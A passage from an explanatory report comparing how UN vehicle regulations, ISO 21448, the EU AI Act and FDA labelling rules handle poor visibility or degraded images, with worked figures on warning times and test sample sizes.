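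The regulation limits how long a driver may look away before the system must respond, but it sets no comparable limit on how long the cameras may go without a usable view before the driver gets a warning. Above 10 km/h, the system must tell a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds to look back at the road. It must escalate that request within another 3 seconds and tell the driver to take control at most 5 seconds after that. At 30 metres per second, the car can travel 150 metres before the first request and 390 metres before the last.

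Its numerical test criterion applies to other abilities, such as avoiding a stationary car. A manufacturer may claim an ability if the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority runs each basic test twice, and a third time if one run fails. A system that succeeds only 70% of the time would pass this check about 78% of the time, so the 90% claim depends mainly on the manufacturer's own evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% would take at least 29 tests, even if the system passed them all.

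United Nations (2025) gave notice of amendments to Regulation 171 that took effect on 26 September 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a further series. In a working-party record published by GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative warned that the new provisions on hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. If drivers relax more as a result, they will need earlier warnings about poor visibility.

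Proposals from spring 2026 would clarify the older versions' requirement to detect boundaries. One of them, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would also let systems omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at speeds up to 130 km/h.

### Automated driving under Regulations 157 and 185

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane and the driver may stop watching until the system signals them to take over. It requires the system to detect environmental conditions that reduce its detection range and to compensate, for example by slowing down. The UNECE text also requires self-checks "to confirm system performance at all times", such as checking that the system has detected an object at or beyond its declared range since the trip began.

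The manufacturer must also base the system's maximum speed on that range, up to 130 km/h. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 127 metres to stop from 130 km/h. If fog cuts its range to 60 metres, it has to slow to 86 km/h to be able to stop for a stationary car. Under this rule, poor visibility limits the car's speed even if the driver never looks at a warning.

After asking the driver to take over, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins stopping the car. That is plenty of time for the average driver in the takeover studies but not for the slowest. An earlier version of the UNECE regulation requires screens that the driver is using for other activities to switch off as soon as the request appears.

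The UN adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the new Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and on-road monitoring. For a car without a driver, the safety case has to show what the car does when its sensors can no longer see its surroundings.

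### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a function instead of a broken part. For example, a camera dazzled by the sun may be working as designed. Developers identify the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare, then reduce the risk and test the result. They also search for dangerous conditions they had not foreseen.

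A developer following the standard would ask whether the system can recognise glare and whether the driver could respond in time. But the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and developers set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it and choose very different warning times.

### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act bear on degraded images, but they apply only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk:

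- Article 13 requires instructions that describe a system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to stay aware of the risk of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".
- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults.

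A hospital could learn from the instructions that motion blur lowers accuracy and still get no warning about the blurred scan on the screen. Article 14 also relies heavily on awareness, which is unlikely to be enough, given how the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment performed.

None of the three articles applies yet. The European Union amended the act in July 2026, leaving their wording unchanged but postponing the high-risk rules. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that medical devices belong to the second group. The European Commission may limit specific duties for these devices where medical law already gives equivalent protection.

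Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged older model that does not meet these rules.

Cars are in a part of Annex I to which Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly. The 2026 amendments moved machinery there too, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A general app that describes photographs to blind people would probably not count as high-risk, even if someone used it to read a medicine label.

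### US rules for image-based medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets conditions for each type of device instead of a single rule for all medical AI. For several types of radiology software, including programs that flag urgent scans, the FDA requires the labelling to describe situations in which the device may fail, and gives "poor image quality" as an example.

That tells a hospital about the risk in advance, but it does not by itself require the software to recognise a poor image. Some products, such as IDx-DR, do check image quality. The labelling rules don't set a common limit on how many unreadable images a device may accept.

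### Rules and research measure different things

The table compares what each set of rules requires when an image is too poor to use.

| Rules | Detect the problem? | Tell the user? | Numerical limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Must aim to for fog and similar conditions; must for blocked sensors | Yes, once detected | None for detecting or warning of a poor view |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Yes, if the driver has to take over | Normally at least 10 seconds for the driver to respond; speed depends on detection range |
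| ISO 21448 | Developer must analyse the risk | Depends on the analysis | Set by the developer |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Not specifically | In the instructions | None |
| FDA labelling rules for some radiology software | Not specifically | On the label | None |

Only Regulation 157 both requires the car to detect reduced visibility and sets numerical limits on what happens next. But its 10-second period starts when the car signals the driver to take over, not when fog begins to hide the road.

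None of these rules sets a limit on expected calibration error or error-detection AUROC, and neither metric measures whether a warning came in time. The rules' vague wording on timing has some justification, because one fixed warning time would be too short at motorway speed and needlessly long in a car park.

A regulator could instead set separate limits for each use and test systems against them on images with known damage. For a car, the limits could cover the share of foggy approaches in which a warning comes at least 5 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle, and the number of false alarms per hour of clear driving. For a scan reader, they could cover the share of unreadable scans it accepts and the share of readable ones it rejects.

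Testing such limits takes far more runs than Regulation 171's basic tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car warns in time on at least 95% of foggy approaches, a manufacturer would need 59 runs without a failure. If the limit were 99%, the manufacturer would need 299.
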